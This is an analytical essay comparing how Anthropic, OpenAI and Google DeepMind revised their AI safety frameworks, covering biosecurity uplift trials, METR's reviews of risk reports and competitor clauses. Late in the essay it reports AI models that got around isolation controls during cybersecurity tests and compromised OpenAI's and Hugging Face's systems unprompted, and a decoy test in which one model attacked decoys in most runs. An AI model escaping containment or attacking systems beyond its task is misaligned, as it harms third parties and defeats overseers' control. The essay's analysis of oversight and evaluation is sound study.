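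The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance and with non-pathogenic materials on five tasks that together model how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

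| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Estimated success on a typical task, relative to internet only | 1.4 times (95% range 0.74 to 2.62) | 1 |

The groups differed by one person on the main measure. More people with AI completed the cell-growing task, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The last row is an estimate the researchers made afterwards by pooling all five tasks. It ranges from AI making success about a quarter less likely to making it more than two and a half times as likely. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

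These results support Anthropic's claim. They make a very large effect unlikely for mid-2025 models, but they can't distinguish a negligible effect from a doubling of success. The researchers also caution against using the results to estimate the worst case, because better tools or more skilled users might get more out of the same models.

Anthropic's explanation for the ambiguity is only partly right. The company stresses that stronger models arrive before such studies end, and Claude Opus 4.1 did reach participants four days before this study finished. But the trial would have been inconclusive even if no new model had appeared. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A larger or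 longer trial could have reduced this part of the uncertainty.

Another Anthropic trial gave a more worrying result. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and Deloitte consultants graded the plans. People using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent, compared with 25 percent for people with only the internet. That is 2.53 times as high, not far below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, though every plan contained critical failures. AI therefore helped a good deal with written plans and perhaps a little with laboratory work. Experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters in a real attack.

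Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial for Opus 4.6. It reserves these expensive trials for weaker models, where it needs to decide whether ASL-3 safeguards are necessary. Opus 4.6 gets those safeguards regardless, so that decision didn't require a trial. But Anthropic also says that ambiguous evidence weakens its case to governments. The ambiguity was real, and Anthropic chose not to gather some of the evidence that might have reduced it.

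If this is the trial Anthropic meant, it can't have prompted the rewrite. Karnofsky began pushing for a new policy in February 2025, four months before the trial's first session, so the results at most confirmed a view he already held.

In the October 2026 reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei cited worrying trials but did not identify them. They may have involved newer models. If so, the evidence may be less ambiguous than it was in February, but outsiders can't tell without knowing which trials he meant.

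### Two accounts of version 3.0

Anthropic and Karnofsky explained the rewrite on the same day, so their accounts are easy to compare. Anthropic lists the political climate as one of three causes, while Karnofsky puts design flaws first and denies that the company had just realized sufficient regulation was unlikely.

Both accounts can be true. Karnofsky denies that political news triggered the change, because he thinks the poor prospects for regulation had been clear for some time. Anthropic says politics was part of the problem, but it doesn't claim to have learned this only recently.

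Karnofsky's argument also depends on politics more than his summary suggests. He says the situation might be different if there were broad support for treating AI like nuclear power and slowing it down as much as necessary. He expects a company that paused alone "in today's political environment" to look deluded. With broader support, a pause might persuade governments to act, and the old design would look less flawed. The two accounts therefore differ mainly in emphasis.

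Whether the design or the political climate was the main problem still affects what Anthropic learned. If it was the design, the company learned something about how to write these policies that should hold whatever governments do. If it was the political climate, the company was adapting to circumstances and would have a reason to restore firmer commitments when the climate improves. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it would do so.

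Someone with access could investigate this by reading what Karnofsky wrote when he first proposed the change. Those documents would support his account if they were mostly about distorted risk assessments and confused priorities, but Anthropic's version would look more complete if they dwelt on the prospects for regulation. Agreement between the published accounts is weak corroboration, because Karnofsky wrote his essay to accompany the announcement.

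### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's risk reporting, with some access to private evidence. In March 2026 it published *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of organizations using it. METR assessed the original report of February 11 and a revised version it received on March 3. It judged that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

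METR was more critical of the February Risk Report's section on automated research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it. To reach that conclusion about the risk, METR relied heavily on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

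Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the automated tests had become too easy for its models. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer, "unlikely", covered everything below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

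Five of the 16 participants initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their responses, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that this count wrongly included one person who had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The survey gives modest support to Karnofsky's account of pressure on the people who judge capabilities, and it is probably as close as outsiders can get to checking that account. Anthropic conducted it while the old policy was in force. It told staff at the start that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and it asked in the crucial table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". A team under pressure to find the model safe might well have written such questions and followed up only with the people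 who gave worrying answers. But an honest team in a hurry might have done the same if it thought those people had misread the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had been wrong to be skeptical of Anthropic's risk reports, because the company had disclosed alarming things it did not have to. His reaction is some early support for Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once its conclusions no longer triggered drastic requirements.

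Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the new misalignment assessment on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. A week later Mowshowitz summarized METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

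The sharpest disagreement was over how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

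METR published a broader investigation the same day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes its main finding as capabilities progressing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in its policy. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view and had not seen the unredacted report. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and before the end of the month it said it had met it. The reviewers' doubts were well founded, although a range that starts at 1.3 is also consistent with Anthropic's more cautious judgment in August.

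Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning either. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers have to trust METR on much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

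Some critics don't think METR has earned that trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is evidence of independence, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest or give METR any power over the company.

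METR also did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and says it lacks the relevant expertise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, as another evaluator. SecureBio has the expertise, but it helped develop some of the biology tests whose results it might have to judge.

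## Why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar revisions

Outsiders can check only part of what Anthropic says it learned, so it would help to know whether its rivals reached the same conclusions on their own. At first sight, they seem to have done so. Between October 2024 and February 2026, all three companies made more allowance for their competitors' behavior and came to rely on written arguments that a model was safe enough. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also separated their own plans from their recommendations for the whole industry.

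| Change | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor clause | September 2023 for extreme emergencies, broadened October 2024 | February 2025 | April 2025 |
| Written safety arguments | October 2024 | February 2025 | April 2025 |
| Company plans kept apart from advice to the industry | February 2026 | February 2025 | Not in the April 2025 version |

### Competitor clauses

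A competitor clause lets a developer relax its requirements if rivals go ahead without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that if a terrorist can already get help from one company's unprotected model, another company's filters protect hardly anyone. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found such comparisons with rivals, some only implied, in at least six of the thirteen frameworks that existed by October 2025.

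Anthropic's 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency. In October 2024 the company extended it to ordinary competition in a footnote to the policy's rule on amendments. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because doing so would add little to the danger.

Google DeepMind's first framework had no such provision. In version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company warned that whether it adopted its own protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, called security "a collective-action problem", meaning that one company's precautions lose much of their value if the rest of the field doesn't take them.

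OpenAI added its clause two months later and attached the most conditions. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The table compares the three clauses with the one METR proposed in September 2023.

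| Condition | METR's proposal | Anthropic, 2024 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try other remedies first | Yes | No | No | No |
| Confirm what the rival has done | No | No | No | Yes |
| Be open about it | Tell staff, board and authorities that its own scaling is unsafe | Acknowledge the overall risk, its own share included | No | Announce the change publicly |
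| Press for regulation | Yes | Yes, in the United States | No | No |
| Stay safer than the rival | No | No | No | Yes |

Google DeepMind deleted its sentence in September 2025 without explaining why, but it continued to compare itself with rivals. Under version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), staff who judge whether safeguards are adequate can consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and less protected, and they do not have to disclose that they relied on the comparison. The company also loosened its conditions for lowering its recommended security. In February, it said it might do so if similar models were widely available and had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. By September, it required only that similar public models had weaker security.

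Anthropic's February 2026 appendix reversed the logic of its earlier clause. The old clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards only if a rival had crossed a threshold unprotected or was about to. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are far behind or are being careful themselves, so it can go ahead if it doesn't know what they are doing. If it justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, and judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must explain the comparison and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

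Williams and colleagues doubt that the clauses work as intended. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. An AI company would have to show that a rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would leave the total risk about the same. The last claim is often untrue. An attacker may not know about the rival's model, may find it awkward to use, or may get more from two models than from either alone. Accidents also become more common as more people use poorly protected models. If two models each have a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2 percent.

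Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. The lesson that test results can be ambiguous is awkward for the companies, because it is a reason to distrust any clause that depends on judging another developer's model.

### Written arguments and advice to the industry

Anthropic said it had drawn on safety cases when it introduced its capability and safeguards reports in October 2024. Google DeepMind adopted the term "safety case" in February 2025 and required a corporate body to approve the safety case before general release of a model that had reached a critical level. OpenAI followed in April 2025 with its Safeguards Reports, which must include an assessment of the remaining risk.

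Google DeepMind separated its own plans from its advice to others a year before Anthropic did. In February 2025 it described some protections as "recommendations for the industry collectively". For models able to fully automate AI research, it recommended security at about RAND's fourth level, SL4, but stressed that the whole field had to adopt it. Anthropic's 2026 recommendations call for roughly the same level at a similar threshold, and the company cites the same collective action problem.

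OpenAI did not follow them. Its 2025 framework says the company will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the competitor clause also covers Critical models, and OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached that level.

### Persuasion and manipulation

The companies moved in opposite directions on persuasion. OpenAI had tracked it as a dangerous capability since 2023 but stopped in April 2025. The company said that many of the problems needed systemic or societal solutions, and that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. That definition requires death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

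Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Flynn and colleagues attributed the addition to the company's own research on how AI manipulates people. A company representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for this ability (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The following March, Google DeepMind (2026) described experiments in which researchers measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a group without AI or to one of two groups in which a model tried to steer them. The researchers then measured attitudes again and looked for changes in behavior.

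In March 2025 Anthropic took a third position, recognizing the risks of highly persuasive AI but saying the ability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagreed less about the facts of manipulation than their decisions suggest. Google DeepMind thought that the harm would arrive slowly and that society could defend itself, so it recommended the lowest security level it assigns to any threshold. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow harm that society can resist would probably fail that test, so OpenAI could have agreed with all of Google DeepMind's description and still left manipulation out. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz similarly argues that OpenAI sees the danger as mundane and reversible, though he doubts it will stay that way.

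The legal situation had also changed between the two decisions. In July 2025 the European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which names harmful manipulation as one of four main risks. A month later METR (2025) released a model framework, based mainly on the code, that any developer could copy. Google DeepMind's revision followed in September and used the code's term for the risk. The company may have wanted to add the category anyway, since it had been researching manipulation, but the code gave it a reason to do so that summer.

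OpenAI's later documents are better evidence of the law's effect. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators, includes harmful manipulation, even though OpenAI still thought that monitoring after release was probably a better answer than testing before it. OpenAI set out detailed tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation. The document also covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Those figures match California's SB 53 and are far below the ones in OpenAI's voluntary framework.

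The wording is also similar. Google DeepMind had called its manipulation threshold exploratory and "subject to further research", and added that it "may be substantially changed over time". OpenAI called its own manipulation tier exploratory and used both of the quoted phrases. The two teams are unlikely to have written this independently, so probably either OpenAI borrowed from Google DeepMind or both borrowed from another source.

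### Five explanations

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argue that organizations in the same field often adopt the same practices because this makes them look legitimate, whether or not they work any better. They describe three kinds of pressure that make organizations more alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organization depends. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy one another when they are uncertain what to do. Normative pressure comes from professionals who share training and contacts and take the same ideas from one employer to the next.

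DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations to copy each other most when their goals are ambiguous and nobody knows which methods achieve them. Safety frameworks fit that description well, because no company can tell whether its framework has prevented a catastrophe.

"The Iron Cage Revisited" describes three pressures that make organizations alike, which here correspond to outside rules, imitation, and shared advisers and staff. Companies can also grow alike because they face the same competition or have each discovered the same fact. We should expect to see different evidence under each of these five explanations.

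| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected content |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Soon after each company's own experience | Different evidence and somewhat different remedies |
| Imitation | After another company publishes | Borrowed structure, wording or credits |
| Competitive pressure | As a rule becomes expensive or rivals catch up | Relief from the costliest rules |
| Shared advisers and staff | After the idea appears in the advisers' work | The advisers' concepts and conditions |
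| Outside rules | Near a deadline or a new law | The rule's categories, even where a company disagrees |

### Comparing the explanations with the record

Independent discovery is a poor explanation for the competitor clauses. When Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, all its models still ran under ASL-2. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Neither company had been forced to choose between keeping expensive protections and matching a rival that had none, so neither could have learned from running its framework that it needed an exception for that situation. They might have learned it by watching the market, and OpenAI did cite the growing number of companies building frontier models, but that growth was public knowledge.

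The ambiguity of biology tests is a better candidate. OpenAI reports that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but that passing them doesn't establish that a model has it. It says it has treated models as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, and Anthropic did the same in May 2025. Both companies faced the problem with their own models, so their experiences are at least partly independent. But Anthropic cited the ambiguity as a reason to give up commitments tied to its thresholds, while OpenAI kept a system of tiers. Their agreement therefore supports the claim that the tests are inconclusive, but not Anthropic's remedy.

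Companies acknowledge some of the imitation. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI says its use of capability and safeguards reports "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". In the next footnote, it says it based its criteria for choosing which dangers to track partly on Meta's framework, published two months earlier. The first footnote in Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies alongside METR's proposal. By April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also referred to Anthropic's document for complying with SB 53.

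Google DeepMind published the distinction between company plans and industry recommendations before Anthropic did, so the other companies were not always copying Anthropic. This does not prove that Anthropic took the idea from Google DeepMind, since Campos and Collman had both suggested something close to it in 2023.

The companies published their competitor clauses in an order consistent with imitation, but the conditions differ too much for simple copying. OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival it was responding to, a condition that neither Anthropic nor METR had asked for. If OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, it also made the clause stricter.

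METR probably had more influence on the clauses than any one company did. It had published the idea by September 2023, when it was consulting several parties about these policies. Anthropic says it designed its policy in the spirit of METR's framework, Google DeepMind cites METR, and OpenAI credits METR's proposal in its 2026 document. Karnofsky, who had helped METR with its proposal, later led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. All three companies also discuss safety practices through the Frontier Model Forum or draw on its publications.

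METR doesn't sell AI models, so its support for a competitor clause is some evidence that the idea is reasonable on its merits. But this doesn't explain why Google DeepMind and OpenAI waited about a year and a half to follow METR's advice. It also doesn't explain why none of the three companies' clauses requires a company to try everything else first or to declare its own scaling unsafe. Those were the most demanding parts of METR's proposal, and competitive pressure would lead a company to drop them.

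Competitive pressure is also consistent with how the companies treated security against states. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both turned SL4 into a recommendation for all developers, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that SL4 might have "substantial innovation costs". As of October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, no company had openly given competitive disadvantage in its framework as a reason for comparing itself with rivals. Anthropic came closer in February 2026, when it argued that responsible developers who paused would lose their ability to do safety research.

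Competitive pressure doesn't make these arguments wrong, since the same competition gives the companies both an argument for the revisions and a motive to make them. OpenAI's promise to remain safer than its rival is harder to explain as a response to pressure, because it limits how far the company can relax its safeguards under the clause. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold is a weaker exception because the company attached no expensive security measures to it.

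Outside rules explain the timing of the revisions better than they explain the competitor clauses. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of its framework a few days before that summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks the same month. But the Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The commitments made no exception for reckless competitors, so the competitor clauses weakened that promise.

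The newer laws came too late to have caused the clauses, which all three companies had by April 2025. The European code followed in July, California enacted SB 53 in September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. Drafts were circulating earlier, but no company has cited them as a reason for its clause.

These rules did affect what the companies wrote next. Anthropic says it handles SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in its separate compliance document, not in its voluntary policy. Google DeepMind's own framework, by contrast, has referred since September 2025 to managing "systemic risk", a term from the EU's AI Act. The code may also have influenced Google DeepMind's decision that month to drop the sentence about depending on other companies. Williams and colleagues found it unclear whether European rules allow a developer to excuse safety risks by pointing to competitors.

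### Why three similar accounts are not three confirmations

Agreement among the companies would be strong evidence if each had reached its conclusion separately. Suppose a company would call a rule unworkable nine times in ten if it was, and three times in ten if it wasn't. One such report is then three times as likely if the rule was unworkable as if it wasn't, and three independent reports are 27 times as likely. That ratio is lower if there is some chance that the second and third companies simply repeated the first.

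| Chance that each later company repeats the first | Combined strength of three reports | Confidence that the rule was unworkable, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 96% |
| 50% | 6.4 | 87% |
| 80% | 3.9 | 80% |
| Certain | 3 | 75% |

If the later companies always repeat the first, their reports add no evidence. A shared motive also weakens the evidence, even without copying. If all three companies want to drop the rule and would call it unworkable 60% of the time even if it were workable, each report has a strength of only 1.5. The three reports together have a strength of about 3.4, only slightly more than one report from the less biased company in the first example.

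These numbers also favor the companies more than the evidence warrants, because only Anthropic has given a detailed account. The three companies mostly have only the revisions in common, and any of the five explanations could account for those.

Better evidence of independence could exist inside the companies. If a Google DeepMind memo from before October 2024 described a security project that failed because other developers would not cooperate, it would show that the company had its own reason for a competitor clause before Anthropic published the broader version. Test results would also help if each company had found the same problem using different methods on different models. So would a record of staff rejecting a rival's revision because it conflicted with their own experience.

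Differences in the companies' mistakes would also be evidence that they worked independently, since each company working alone should have misjudged different things and had to correct them later. Shared mistakes would suggest copying more strongly than shared successes, just as identical wrong answers from two students tell a teacher more than identical right ones.

Persuasion is the clearest case of the companies deciding for themselves, at least until the law gave them the same category. Google DeepMind's experiments could now test whether its reasons hold up outside the company. If OpenAI ran comparable experiments on its own models and published the results, outsiders could see whether the two companies were facing the same facts.

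## Whether later conduct bore out the stated lessons

Similar accounts from three rivals can't confirm one another, but each company's later conduct can support or undermine its own. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on February 24, 2026. Over the next nine months or so, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their training, and Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for accelerated AI research.

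### What each reading predicts

Each lesson behind version 3.0 implies something about how Anthropic would behave next.

| Lesson behind version 3.0 | If Anthropic learned it | If Anthropic mainly wanted more freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable public goals get safety work done | It meets most of its goals, including tedious ones | Deadlines slip, and goals shrink or disappear |
| A company is more candid when its findings trigger no drastic rule | It publishes unwelcome findings | Its reports stay reassuring |
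| A company can stop when stopping is wise, without having promised to | It stops at least once at real cost | Its caution ends where the cost begins |

As early as April, Mowshowitz wrote that many people now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but "nothing that would much interfere with business plans". But Anthropic had said, in a passage Williams and Freund quote, that falling short of its goals would "reflect poorly" on the company.

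The prediction about candor has held up fairly well. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August and disclosed that its biology filters had not run on contractors' chats. Its public roadmap has been slower to change. In October it still included a judgment dated February 22 that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "very low (though not negligible)".

### Anthropic's public goals

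Anthropic logs each change to its roadmap with a date and usually a reason. The table covers the log through October 19, 2026.

| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| Launch ambitious "moonshot" security projects | Met by April 2 |
| Write an internal report on data retention | Met on March 29 |
| Set a further data retention goal, or announce that there won't be one | Announced on May 5 that there won't be one |
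| Finish the first phase of the moonshot projects by May 15 | Deadline moved to September 30, then "broadly" met |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Met by July 8 |
| Build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the bug bounty | Met ahead of the January 1, 2027 deadline |
| Keep Claude in line with its constitution, the document that describes how it should behave | Partly carried out, then retired on October 19 |
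| Investigate attacks with little or no human help | Due January 1, 2027 |
| Record all critical AI development work centrally and have AI analyze the records | Due January 1, 2027 |
| Achieve most of a long list of security improvements | Due July 1, 2027, with two areas added in October |

The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. Anthropic tested its automated system on the same eight questions it had given bounty hunters, against three generations of its biology filters. In 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. The system took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the results itself, and it has promised a fuller account. Still, it had been only moderately confident of success when it set the goal.

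The moonshot projects were four and a half months late. Anthropic said it had moved resources to a long list of ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more good. That explanation is consistent with Karnofsky's complaint that the old policy had drawn effort away from small, dull fixes. The delay also shows how easily a company can replace one public deadline with another.

During the project, experience seems to have moved Anthropic toward a stricter measure, which rarely happened in the revisions of its policy. In May the company doubted that isolated networks, which have no connection to the outside world, would be feasible in the next year or two. It then built prototypes and measured how much they would reduce productivity. By October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future". However, the plan has no date, and the prototypes did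 not include matching physical security.

The retired alignment goal, which had a target date of October 1, is the worst entry in the log. Anthropic had checked a sample of its training data and rewards against the constitution, found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped making the check routinely. That is a reasonable lesson to draw about that check. But Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than it intended, and it retired that part of the goal too. Alignment, one of the roadmap's four areas, now has no dated goal of its own, two months after the company raised its estimate of the danger. Anthropic says it is considering which alignment goals would be most effective.

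The data retention decision raises a different doubt. Anthropic declined to set a new public goal because it thought other internal processes would advance the work. That may be true, but the argument for the roadmap is that public goals do this better than internal processes.

The log shows a better record than I would expect from the rationalization column of the first table. Anthropic met four goals, met one late, retired one and chose not to replace one. But none of the goals required it to withhold a product or postpone a training run, so the log is also consistent with Mowshowitz's forecast of some effort without changes to business plans.

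### The research threshold and the six-week delay

In its October roadmap, Anthropic wrote that its AI systems might dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have accomplished most of its listed goals by then. It reached that point sooner than it expected, stating in a November securities filing that it had met the AI research threshold. At the time of its last update, it had finished the policymakers' roadmap and the jailbreak system, and had broadly finished the moonshots. The automated investigations and the central monitoring were still unfinished, and the alignment goal was no longer listed, so it is debatable whether the company had accomplished most of its goals.

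Meeting the threshold mainly commits Anthropic to pursue its roadmap goals and get outside review of some risk reports. Under Version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have required much more: at least ASL-4 security, and a halt to training equally capable models until that security was ready. Karnofsky had feared a pause of years. The old rule applied to individual models, and Anthropic placed its newest one below the threshold, so the rule might not have taken effect yet. Even so, the company removed it only nine months before announcing that it had met the successor threshold. Karnofsky could say this timing shows how soon an unworkable rule would have caused trouble, but critics could respond that Anthropic dropped its commitment shortly before it would have had to honor it.

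On November 30, Amodei (2026) nevertheless announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

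Amodei calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He describes the new measures as voluntary first steps toward rules he wants governments to adopt, and as a demonstration that the company believes in them.

The delay will probably have little direct effect on when dangerous AI arrives, because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue. The time could still be useful if staff fix security problems that would be harder to fix once training begins.

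The pause in releases may cost Anthropic more than the training delay, because it affects products the company could sell and has no fixed end. Ending the pause depends on the filters improving, which makes it the closest thing in the announcement to an if-then commitment.

### OpenAI's slowdown

OpenAI stopped or slowed work several times in 2026. Much of the affected work was reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

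| Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| July | Stops research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restores them in stages |
| August 7 | Says it can't rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, and slows its development |
| August 18 | Reports a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, keeps its largest planned run on hold, and announces the framework rewrite |
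| August 28 | Restarts the large run |
| September 1 | Rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 20 to October 1 | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |

The sequence began with the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to attack either.

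OpenAI's account of what it learned from the Hugging Face breach is much more specific than the "lessons from the field" it cited in 2025, because it identifies the event, the mistaken belief and the new rule. Before the breach, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, nobody was monitoring the model involved because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It says this monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored (the computing power used to run the models).

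OpenAI also turned the incident into a test. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation its models had been working on and surrounded them with decoy systems that a model might attack instead of solving the task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. The company acknowledges that the results apply only to the test conditions. But an outsider can trace how the incident led to the test and how the test was used to compare two models.

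OpenAI had not learned enough from its first failure to prevent a second, but it did stop again when it found out. In August the company had described new barriers designed to stop a single compromised task from reaching the internet. In September a research model gained limited internet access anyway, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, says that frontier training now has no live internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* adds that the company now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, and that it had concluded isolation alone could not contain highly capable ones.

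### Whether OpenAI's earlier rules had covered the problem

OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during the development of Critical models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company was slowing Astra's development, as the framework required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber dangers.

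The episode therefore fits poorly with Anthropic's view that fixed thresholds resolve little. OpenAI could not at first rule out that Astra had the dangerous ability, but it resolved the doubt in 25 days. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws during that testing. It also built a chain of attacks that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

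Cyber abilities are easier to test than biological ones because a working attack on a test computer directly proves the ability, while nobody can safely let novices try to make a real bioweapon. The ambiguity Anthropic reported may therefore come more from biology than from thresholds in general. Anthropic had also removed cyber dangers from its policy altogether in February, less than six months before a cyber threshold slowed its rival.

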